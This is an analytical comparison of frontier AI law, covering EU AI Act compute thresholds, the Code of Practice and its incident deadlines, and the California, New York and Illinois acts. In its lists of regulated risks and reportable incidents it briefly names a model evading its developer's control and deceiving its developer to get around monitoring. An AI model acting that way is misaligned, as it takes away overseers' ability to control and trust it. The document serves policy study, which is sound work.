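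A crude compute threshold can be acceptable if someone corrects its mistakes. In the EU, a provider can contest the classification of a model above the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it, although the Commission has to notice the model first, which may take time. The US definitions are fixed, so a model trained with 9×10^25 operations is not a frontier model no matter what it can do. The o3-mini example is therefore mainly an argument against relying on compute thresholds alone, rather than against compute thresholds in general.

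### How many models cross the lines?

Epoch AI's list, which ends with releases from mid-2025, identifies 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations and 22 more that might have been. Only twelve developers made the 33. Two of the models, Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4, have numerical estimates above 10^26.

That list is now well out of date, and the best figures for the end of 2026 are projections. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates from past trends and projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (about 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. It counts a model and its later post-trained versions as one, so a law that treated each version separately would cover more models.

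Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, project the total computing available for AI and divide it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. By the end of 2028, they expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP (middle estimate 165) and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP (middle estimate 81). These figures are an uncertain guide to how many models will be regulated, because some will never reach the EU or US market.

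Both forecasts nevertheless imply that a threshold that covered a handful of models when legislators chose it will cover many ordinary ones within a few years. The change can be quick. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations*, published in March 2025, still placed 10^26 above the frontier, although xAI had released Grok-3 in February at more than four times that figure.

One remedy is a threshold that rises with the largest training run. If the law covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest one so far, Kumar and Manning would expect it to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, close to the number Erben and colleagues recommend. With Grok-3 as the largest model, the threshold would have been 4.6×10^25 FLOP.

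The drawback of a moving threshold is that a developer's duties would depend on the size of a competitor's training run, which the competitor may keep secret. It would also release models from regulation because someone else had built a bigger one. That makes sense if the aim is to study the newest models, but not if it is to stop people from using AI to make a biological weapon, because a model doesn't become safer when a bigger one is built.

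### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by making the duties depend on the company rather than the model. Their sample text uses an illustrative threshold, covering anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten firms in the United States are at the frontier, and that group changes much more slowly than the models do.

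They also argue that many of the dangers do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a training method from a poorly guarded developer, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. A developer might also own a highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it. Each could pass its own tests but be dangerous when used with the other. A law that regulates models one at a time would miss all three cases.

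A company-based law also doesn't have to define a "new model". Developers constantly update, combine and fine-tune their models, so a rule that requires a report for every new one leads to arguments about what counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it has found, and separately before a decision that could greatly increase risk. They compare this with finance, where a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas a drug does not usually change in this way after it leaves the factory.

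Critics could object that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries, but this is the easier objection to answer. Courts and regulators have long experience with related companies, a firm at the frontier is hard to hide, and both the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act already count affiliates' revenue together with the company's own.

The objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies with modest budgets is much harder to answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They reply that the largest developers would still need special attention, which is true but doesn't address the risk from smaller companies. A spending threshold of $1 billion would miss a cheap, capable model, just as a compute threshold does. The EU's power to designate individual models at least offers a way to regulate such a model.

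The US executive branch is also considering a version of company-based oversight. A 2026 article in Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules legally bind its members, under a government supervisor. The rules would apply to all frontier developers. The main criticisms are that the industry would capture such a body or that the body would produce stifling rules, and the article proposes to address both through the design of the body's governance. This approach would still need a threshold to define "frontier developer".

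The state laws and the federal bill combine a compute test with a financial one. A company must first train a model above 10^26 operations, and how much it must do then depends on its finances. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such hybrids a sensible intermediate step. But because the heaviest duties apply only to companies that meet *both* tests, they don't apply to a rich company whose models all stay below 10^26 operations, or to a start-up with a huge model and no revenue. If meeting either test were enough, the law would cover both companies, but it would also cover some that pose little danger.

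### A threshold that officials can only raise

The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years, and a change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after its final publication.

As computing gets cheaper and prices rise, a fixed threshold would gradually extend the law to companies that Congress never meant to cover. Letting officials raise the threshold would allow for this, and barring them from lowering it assures smaller developers that the law cannot suddenly be extended to them by an official.

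The bill requires the Under Secretary to choose the compute threshold that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances let smaller models do more, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But if a model trained with 5×10^25 operations turned out to give serious help with a biological weapon, the Under Secretary could not bring its developer under the Act by changing the threshold, and Congress would have to amend the law. In the EU, the Commission could designate that model even if it were below the EU's threshold.

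## What does the EU AI Act require of general-purpose model providers?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and based its rules on how AI is used. The Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, and puts strict rules on high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and the marking of exams. Most other uses have light duties or none. A general-purpose model does not fit into any one level, because companies can build it into products at all of them. In negotiations, the European Parliament wanted binding duties for the companies that train these models, while France, Germany and Italy preferred self-regulation through codes of conduct. The compromise of December 2023 added a separate chapter on models, with legal duties for their providers and a code of practice that providers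 can follow to meet them.

A provider is a company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is headquartered. In the loan example, the provider is the developer. It can place the model on the market by offering it for download, selling access over the internet or, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes, building the model into its own product.

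### Duties for every provider

*Article 53*, the European Commission's official text as amended in July 2026, sets four main duties for every provider. First, the provider must keep a technical file on the model and give it to the authorities on request. The file covers the model's design, its training process and data, and the computing and energy used in training. Second, the provider must give integrators enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. Providers of open-source models are exempt from these two duties unless the model has systemic risk.

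The third duty is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law generally lets companies copy works they can lawfully access to extract data from them, unless the owner has reserved this right, for instance with a machine-readable notice on a website. The provider must use state-of-the-art technology to find and respect such notices. According to the law firm Steptoe (2024), this applies wherever in the world the training takes place, as long as the model is on the EU market. Article 53 does not mention the place of training, so a court may have to settle the point.

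Finally, the provider must publish a summary of the content used to train the model, using a template from the AI Office. This is the only one of the four duties that gives the public any information about the model.

None of these duties obliges a provider to make its model safer. They are mostly duties to keep records and pass on information.

Article 54 also requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before they place a model on the market. Article 52 sets the two-week notification deadline and the procedure for contesting a model's classification.

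### Duties for models with systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the value chain. The impact may come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the law, lists four more duties for the providers of such models:

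- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.
- Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks from the model's development, release or use.
- Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay".
- Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The duties in Article 55 go much further than those in Article 53, but the article does not specify which tests are good enough, how much risk may remain or how many days count as "undue delay". For most leading developers, the Code of Practice supplies this detail.

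### The Code of Practice, step by step

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters cover the duties in Article 53, and the safety and security chapter expands the few lines of Article 55 into ten detailed commitments. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues explain that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these commitments.

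A signatory first writes a safety framework. In it, the company defines tiers of risk, describes the protections each tier requires, estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier its models have reached, and chooses the points during development at which it will run quick, often automated tests. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, and must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. After release, it must review the framework at least once a year, including any cases in which the company failed to follow it.

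The example developer, whose training run lasts ten weeks, knows by the first day of training at the latest that the model will pass 10^25 operations. It must therefore notify the Commission by the end of the second week and have its framework ready by the end of the sixth, while the model is still in training.

**Identifying the risks.** Every signatory must examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
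- people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The provider must also look for other risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society, and then write scenarios showing how each risk could lead to harm.

The hospital cyberattack clearly belongs on this list. The biased loan tool fits less well. The code mentions discrimination among the examples to consider, but a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much smaller models can discriminate too. A provider could reasonably conclude that biased lending is not a systemic risk. Article 55 would then give the loan applicant little protection, and the applicant would have to rely on the Act's rules for high-risk systems and on other law.

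To analyse each risk, the signatory gathers outside evidence, tests the model, works out how it could cause harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests must be at least state of the art and must include open-ended exploration, since a fixed list of questions will miss abilities that nobody expected. One method the code mentions is the "human uplift study", which measures how much better people do at a task with the model's help. The final estimate can be a number or a category such as "moderate" or "critical".

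To continue the analysis after release, the signatory must give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards, along with the model's written reasoning where available. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

To decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, a signatory must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not reached. For cyberattacks, a company might put a model that finds known weaknesses in the first tier and one that breaks into a well-defended network unaided in the third. The signatory then adds a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model and users can defeat its safeguards. If the signatory finds the risk unacceptable, it must not proceed with developing,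 releasing or using the model until it has added protections and repeated the assessment. If the model is already on the market, the signatory may have to restrict or recall it.

The code largely lets the company choose its safeguards for reducing the risk. Its examples include filtering the training data, monitoring requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and giving vetted users access first.

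The chapter requires a signatory to protect its model from theft by its own insiders and by a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. The signatory must plan for a foreign intelligence service, which could have far more resources, only if it expects such an attacker. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little from it.

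Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a report on it for the AI Office. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, state the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold, and include all relevant test results. For each of these tests, it must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that officials can look at more than the scores. It also describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. Signatories must generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

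The AI Office gets the report by the day of release. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim version without delay. Unlike a new medicine, a model doesn't need official approval before it goes on sale, and officials may see the full evidence only after people have started using it.

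The code also includes a commitment on the company's internal organisation. A large signatory can meet it by, among other things, giving a board committee oversight of systemic risk and making an executive who does not run research or products responsible for monitoring that risk. The public disclosure requirement is weaker, because signatories need to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

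### How quickly must a provider report an incident?

The code's reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm and run from the day the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. A signatory must report if it reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| Harm to which the model's involvement led | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
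| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. It must then submit a final report, including an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of the resolution. The news service MLex reports that the Commission has published a template for these reports (*EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*).

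A company has twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack, probably because an early warning is more useful for an attack, which can spread from one hospital to others within days. In the hospital case, the developer would have two days to report the attack if it caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, and five days otherwise. If a patient also died, the developer would have ten days to report the death.

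The deadlines are less strict than they look because they start only when the developer learns that its model was involved. If the attacker used an integrator's programming tool, the developer might not find out for months. The code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to follow media and police reports and to tell integrators, modifiers and users how to report an incident, but people can't report the model's involvement until they notice it.

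These deadlines come from the code. The Act requires only that providers report "without undue delay", so a provider that hasn't signed the code has no fixed deadline under Article 55. Article 3 defines a serious incident as a failure of an AI *system*, but Article 55 applies the term to models. The code fills this gap by covering any listed harm that the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly.

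### What a company gains by signing

Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that companies that decline to sign the code of practice lose the legal certainty that signatories enjoy. That certainty is limited because following the code does not create a presumption that a company complies with the law. Under Articles 53 and 55, that presumption comes from following a "harmonised standard", a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Samwald and colleagues wrote in the code's objectives that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The EU legislature confirmed in 2026 that such codes have limited legal effect.

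The benefit of signing is therefore mainly practical. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance, so a signatory knows which measures the regulator will accept. The Commission also promised signatories some leeway in the first year. Until August 2026, the AI Office would treat those that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith.

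The September 2026 version of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Euronews (2025) reported 26 first signatories in August 2025, and an earlier Commission list has 28 names. Eight of those 28 are missing from the newer list, and one company, AI Studio Delta, is new. None of the eight is a leading model developer.

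xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. It accused the rest of the code of "overreach", according to the news site TechInformed, which also pointed out that no Chinese company was among the first signatories. The leading Chinese developers are still absent from the 2026 list.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code of practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (TechRepublic, *Europe's New AI Rulebook*). All the Act's duties still apply to Meta. But the code's detailed pre-release checks do not bind Meta or the Chinese developers, which have released many of the best-known open-weight models and cannot recall a faulty model once its weights are public.

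### Before release and inside the company

The Act is unclear about unreleased models. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, adds that Article 2(8) puts these models outside the Act's scope. On this reading, a company would have no duties under the Act for an unreleased model.

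Other provisions are hard to reconcile with that reading. The duty to notify the Commission usually arises before training ends, and Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development. Signatories to the code go further, agreeing to test during training, carry out a full risk assessment before release, and protect the weights against theft throughout.

The most sensible reading of these provisions together is that a company that intends to sell a model in the EU must do the preparatory work in time. It is much less clear what applies to a model the company never intends to sell.

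The Commission considers a model used internally to be placed on the market if it serves an internal process that is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer that used an unreleased model to screen job applicants in Paris would therefore have a provider's duties.

If a developer uses a model only to write software for training the model's successor, it could call this research. The AI Office could reply that the work is essential to a product the developer will later sell. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

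A model can pose risks before its release, because a thief could steal it or people could lose control of it. When a signatory to the Code of Practice releases a model, its report must describe how it has used the model internally, including to develop other models. The AI Office therefore learns something about internal use, but only after it has happened. It may learn little about a model that the company never releases.

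### The timetable and the 2026 amendments

The duties for models took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them, and companies have longer to bring older models into line.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Providers of newly released general-purpose models have the duties in Articles 53 to 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce these duties, including with fines |
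| 2 August 2027 | Models released before 2 August 2025 must also comply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to uses such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

In December 2026, a provider therefore needs to know whether its model counts as old or new. A provider that released a model in June 2025 has eight months left to comply, while one that released a model in September 2025 has had the full duties from the start. When a developer updates an old model, it is again difficult to define whether the result is a "new model".

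The last two dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply to uses such as credit scoring from August 2026, because the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. It did not change Articles 51 to 55 or the dates for general-purpose models. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) stresses that the Omnibus did not suspend the AI Act.

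For about sixteen months, the Commission can enforce the developer's duties in the loan example, while the Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to the software firm or the bank. This order makes some sense because the software firm needs the developer's information before it can assess its own tool. But loan applicants have to wait until the end of 2027 for the part of the Act that deals most directly with their problem.

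A few of the amendments do affect model providers:

- The Commission can no longer give a code of practice general legal force through an implementing act (a binding decision on how to apply a law). It now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes the result.
- Model providers may, in exceptional cases, process sensitive personal data to detect and correct harmful bias. The example developer could use data on ethnic origin to look for the flaw behind the biased loan decisions, if no other data would do and it took strict precautions. The amendment does not oblige it to look.
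- The AI Office now supervises most products that a company builds on its own model.
- From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the system has adequate safeguards and this is not its purpose. The ban applies to products rather than models, so it affects a developer mainly through its own apps.

### Are the requirements too vague?

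Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty has some basis. The code repeatedly uses the word "appropriate", which its glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risk, a definition that adds almost nothing. "State of the art" means the forefront of research and practice, beyond what providers already accept as best practice, so a company must meet a standard that its competitors and outside researchers keep raising.

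Samwald and colleagues argue that AI changes too quickly for fixed instructions. For example, a list of approved tests from July 2025 would already be of little use for the models of December 2026. They therefore want readers to interpret the text according to its purpose, and they allow a company to use a different method if it can show equal or better results.

The code specifies who must receive which document by what day, but it is vague about how good a safeguard must be, for which no agreed measure exists. Refusing to sign does not give a company clearer rules, because it then has only the text of Article 55, which is much shorter and vaguer. Meta's other complaint, that the code exceeds the Act, is a better reason not to sign. For example, the Act does not mention board committees or protection for outside evaluators, though both are plausible ways to "assess and mitigate" risk.

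### What does it cost smaller European firms?

More than 40 large companies signed the "Stop the Clock" petition to delay the Act. A common worry is that a large American company can easily afford a compliance department, while a European start-up would have to take engineers away from its product.

Most small firms need to comply only with Article 53, which requires documentation and a copyright policy. The code also makes allowances for small providers of models with systemic risk. These providers can put less detail in their model reports, assign oversight to one board member instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. The same allowances apply to "small mid-caps". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new legal definition of these firms, which have outgrown the small-business category but have fewer than 750 employees and either an annual turnover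 of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Several small European developers, including Pleias and LINAGORA, have signed the code.

The criticism is likely to become stronger with time. On H100 chips at half their peak speed and $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $11 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Such a firm would have the same basic duties as Google, even if its model were far behind the best. The drafters themselves warned of this in their statement on the day of publication, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find another way to confine the duties to the frontier. The Omnibus did not change the threshold.

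### Who decides that a risk is acceptable?

Under the code, the company that wants to sell the model defines the risk tiers, runs most of the tests and decides whether the results are good enough. Two companies with equally dangerous models could set different limits and both follow the code. Each also has a strong financial reason to set its limits high, especially if a competitor is about to release a similar model.

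The company has to justify its limits in writing and give the AI Office that justification unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. If no independent evaluator took part in the tests before release, the company must explain why an exception applied. The AI Office does not have to accept the result. Since August 2026 it can demand information, test the model itself and require further safeguards, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes.

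Supporters also compare the code with what companies did before. CSET describes the safety chapter as a minimum standard well above current industry practice. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists safety frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The five companies wrote their frameworks voluntarily and could change them at will. Under the code, a signatory must explain each change to the AI Office, and if it doesn't follow its own framework, that can become evidence that it has broken the law.

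Even so, the critics have the better argument about the release decision. A regulator that receives the report on release day is poorly placed to stop the release, and for an open-weight model it may already be too late. An exception in the code makes this worse by letting signatories skip some checks, including outside evaluators' access after release, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. If it meets certain other conditions, a model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference, even if nobody has assessed it under the code.

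One remedy is an independent audit before every release. In a survey of experts for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 98 percent considered such audits technically feasible, and the share who agreed that they would effectively reduce risk ranged from 62 to 87 percent across types of risk. These figures reflect opinion, not measured results. Auditors also need a standard. If each company writes its own limits, an auditor can check whether the company kept to them, but not whether they were strict enough. For auditors to judge strictness, the AI Office would have to set at least some common limits, beginning with the four risks that every signatory must already examine.

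## What do California, New York and Illinois require?

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, but three states have passed laws on frontier models. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute think tank, finds that all three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws also share long passages word for word.

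California's first attempt, SB 1047, was stricter, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. It would have required safety protocols before training began and created a state board to issue guidance against unreasonable risks and set auditing standards. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and SB 53 follows their recommendations, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explains. SB 53 keeps the written protocol, now called the safety framework, but omits the board. Earlier versions of the bill also required independent audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million, but legislators removed the audits and cut the maximum fine to $1 million. Illinois has since adopted an audit requirement that starts in 2028.

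New York took a similar path. Its legislature passed a bill that banned the release of any model posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The March 2026 amendments removed the ban and replaced the bill's text with language very close to California's. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls this a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect".

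### Which catastrophes count?

All three laws are about "catastrophic risk" and define it in the same way. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
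- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere, from lawful federal government activity, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

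This definition is much narrower than systemic risk in the EU. It clearly excludes the biased loan tool. The hospital cyberattack is a harder case, even if it injures more than 50 patients. The second item on the list probably applies if the attacker types one instruction and leaves the model to work for two days. It does not seem to apply if the attacker picks the targets and approves each step, because a human is then supervising the attack. This distinction is strange, because a criminal who directs a capable model closely can do at least as much damage as one who leaves it alone.

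### The framework a company writes for itself

The main duty in all three laws falls on large frontier developers. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, in the words of California's statute as reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and how it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

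None of the laws prescribes how developers should handle these subjects. The Assembly committee notes that SB 53 sets no specific standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company could set its threshold for biological weapons so high that none of its models would reach it for years. New York requires slightly more, because a company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois ask how it "approaches" them. This wording may help a regulator who receives a vague document.

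The framework becomes binding once the company has adopted it. Suppose the example developer promises not to release any model that can find unknown software flaws until outside experts have tested it. No state required that promise, but if the developer skips the test, it has violated its own framework and the state's attorney general can seek a fine. Claiming on its website that the test took place would be a further violation, because a large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. No frontier developer, large or small, may mislead people about the catastrophic risks of its models. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time is exempt.

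A developer must review its framework at least once a year. It can change the commitments in it, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. The laws do not require advance notice, so they appear to let a developer weaken a safeguard, release a model a week later and publish the reasons afterwards.

In Illinois, the duty to have a framework starts on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the act takes effect. The delay matters less because a company large enough to be covered by Illinois's law already needs a framework under California's.

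### Releasing a model, and using it before release

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report lists basic facts such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A model card, the document many developers already publish with a new model, is enough if it contains this information. Illinois also requires large developers' summaries to be machine-readable.

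As in the EU, developers don't need approval to release a model. The states get less evidence than the AI Office gets from signatories to the Code of Practice. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and keep the original for five years.

The state laws do better on models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the emergency management agency in Illinois. A developer can set a different schedule on its own in California but needs the office's agreement in New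 York.

Unlike the EU AI Act, the state laws clearly require large developers to manage the risk from models they never intend to sell. The requirement to summarise "any assessment" is weak because the laws do not specify how thorough an assessment must be, so a company with a thin framework will have little to summarise. All three states also keep the summaries confidential.

### What must a developer report, and how fast?

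A frontier developer in California has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

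Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

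New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is shorter than most of those in the EU code, but the code covers many more events, including the theft of model weights itself. Under the state laws, a developer doesn't have to report such a theft until someone is hurt as a result, unless it also counts as another type of reportable incident.

Suppose that in the hospital case the attacker directs the model throughout, several hospitals lose their systems for a week, and one patient dies. A signatory to the EU code that learned of its model's role would have to report both the attack and the death. Under the three state laws, the same developer probably would not have to report either one, because nobody gained unauthorized access to the weights, the model did what its user wanted, and the harm is far below the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion.

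California's legislators deliberately narrowed the list of reportable incidents, limiting some categories to events that cause actual harm. This fits badly with a law meant to gather evidence about risk, because near misses are often the most useful evidence. The state gets a warning before anyone is injured only under the item on deception. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists better information on serious incidents among California's remaining needs. The state's emergency office must publish its first anonymised summary of incidents in 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

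In case Congress acts, all three states also let developers meet certain state duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). In California and New York, this applies only to incident reports. Illinois would accept a federal standard for the whole act, but only if that standard also required independent audits.

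### Employees who report a danger

A company's safety staff can tell whether it follows its framework, which a state official cannot learn from reading the document. SB 53 therefore protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to whoever made a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

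Employees in California can sue if a company retaliates against them for making a report. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The court can also order temporary relief and award lawyers' fees.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies California's whistleblower protections and anonymous reporting channel, but not its rules for lawsuits. Instead, it adds a ban on retaliation to the state's general Whistleblower Act, and the ban covers all employees, not only safety staff. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the internal reporting rules, a ban on local AI regulation and the audits among Illinois's distinctive features. California already had versions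 of the first two, so only the audits are new.

New York's act has no whistleblower provisions. This is its largest gap compared with California's law, because it relies just as heavily on companies' own accounts of what they do.

### Fines and lawsuits

In California, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, failing to file a required report or making a misleading statement. In New York and Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties. The New York and Illinois acts expressly create no private right to sue, so the family of a patient who died in the hospital attack would have to rely on other laws, which the acts leave intact.

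A $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest companies that count as large, those with just over $500 million in revenue. For bigger companies it is negligible, and the bad publicity from a lawsuit probably matters more.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. Each developer files a statement naming its main owners and contacts, and pays a share of the state's cost of running the law. A developer that operates in the state without a current statement can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

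A start-up with a frontier model but little revenue must publish a basic transparency report and report critical incidents. None of the three acts sets a penalty if it fails to do so, because their fines apply only to large frontier developers.

### Why let developers write the rules?

AEI considers mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The drafters of the EU code argued against fixed instructions for the same reason. A company can revise its framework in weeks, but changing a list of tests in a statute would require a new law.

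Ziosi and the co-authors add an argument about evidence. If a state regulates too early, it may entrench rules that don't work, and if it waits for proof, the harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies produce the evidence for later rules. The developers have most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own safeguards and gives public bodies the power to check what they report, an approach the report calls "trust but verify". (One of its authors has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI, though both the report and the law allow for stricter rules later.)

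Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* points out that much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claim to do, and so holds competitors to the same rules. Before 2026, a developer that delayed a release to finish its safety tests could lose customers to one that had quietly dropped the same promise. Now the second developer at least risks a fine. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a wider consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish frameworks, citing the three laws and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

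These are good reasons to start with frameworks that companies write themselves, but weaker reasons to stop there. The argument from evidence in particular weakens as evidence accumulates. Verification is also limited so far. California can read what a company publishes and hear from its employees, but SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check whether it follows its framework.

### A weak promise is easy to keep

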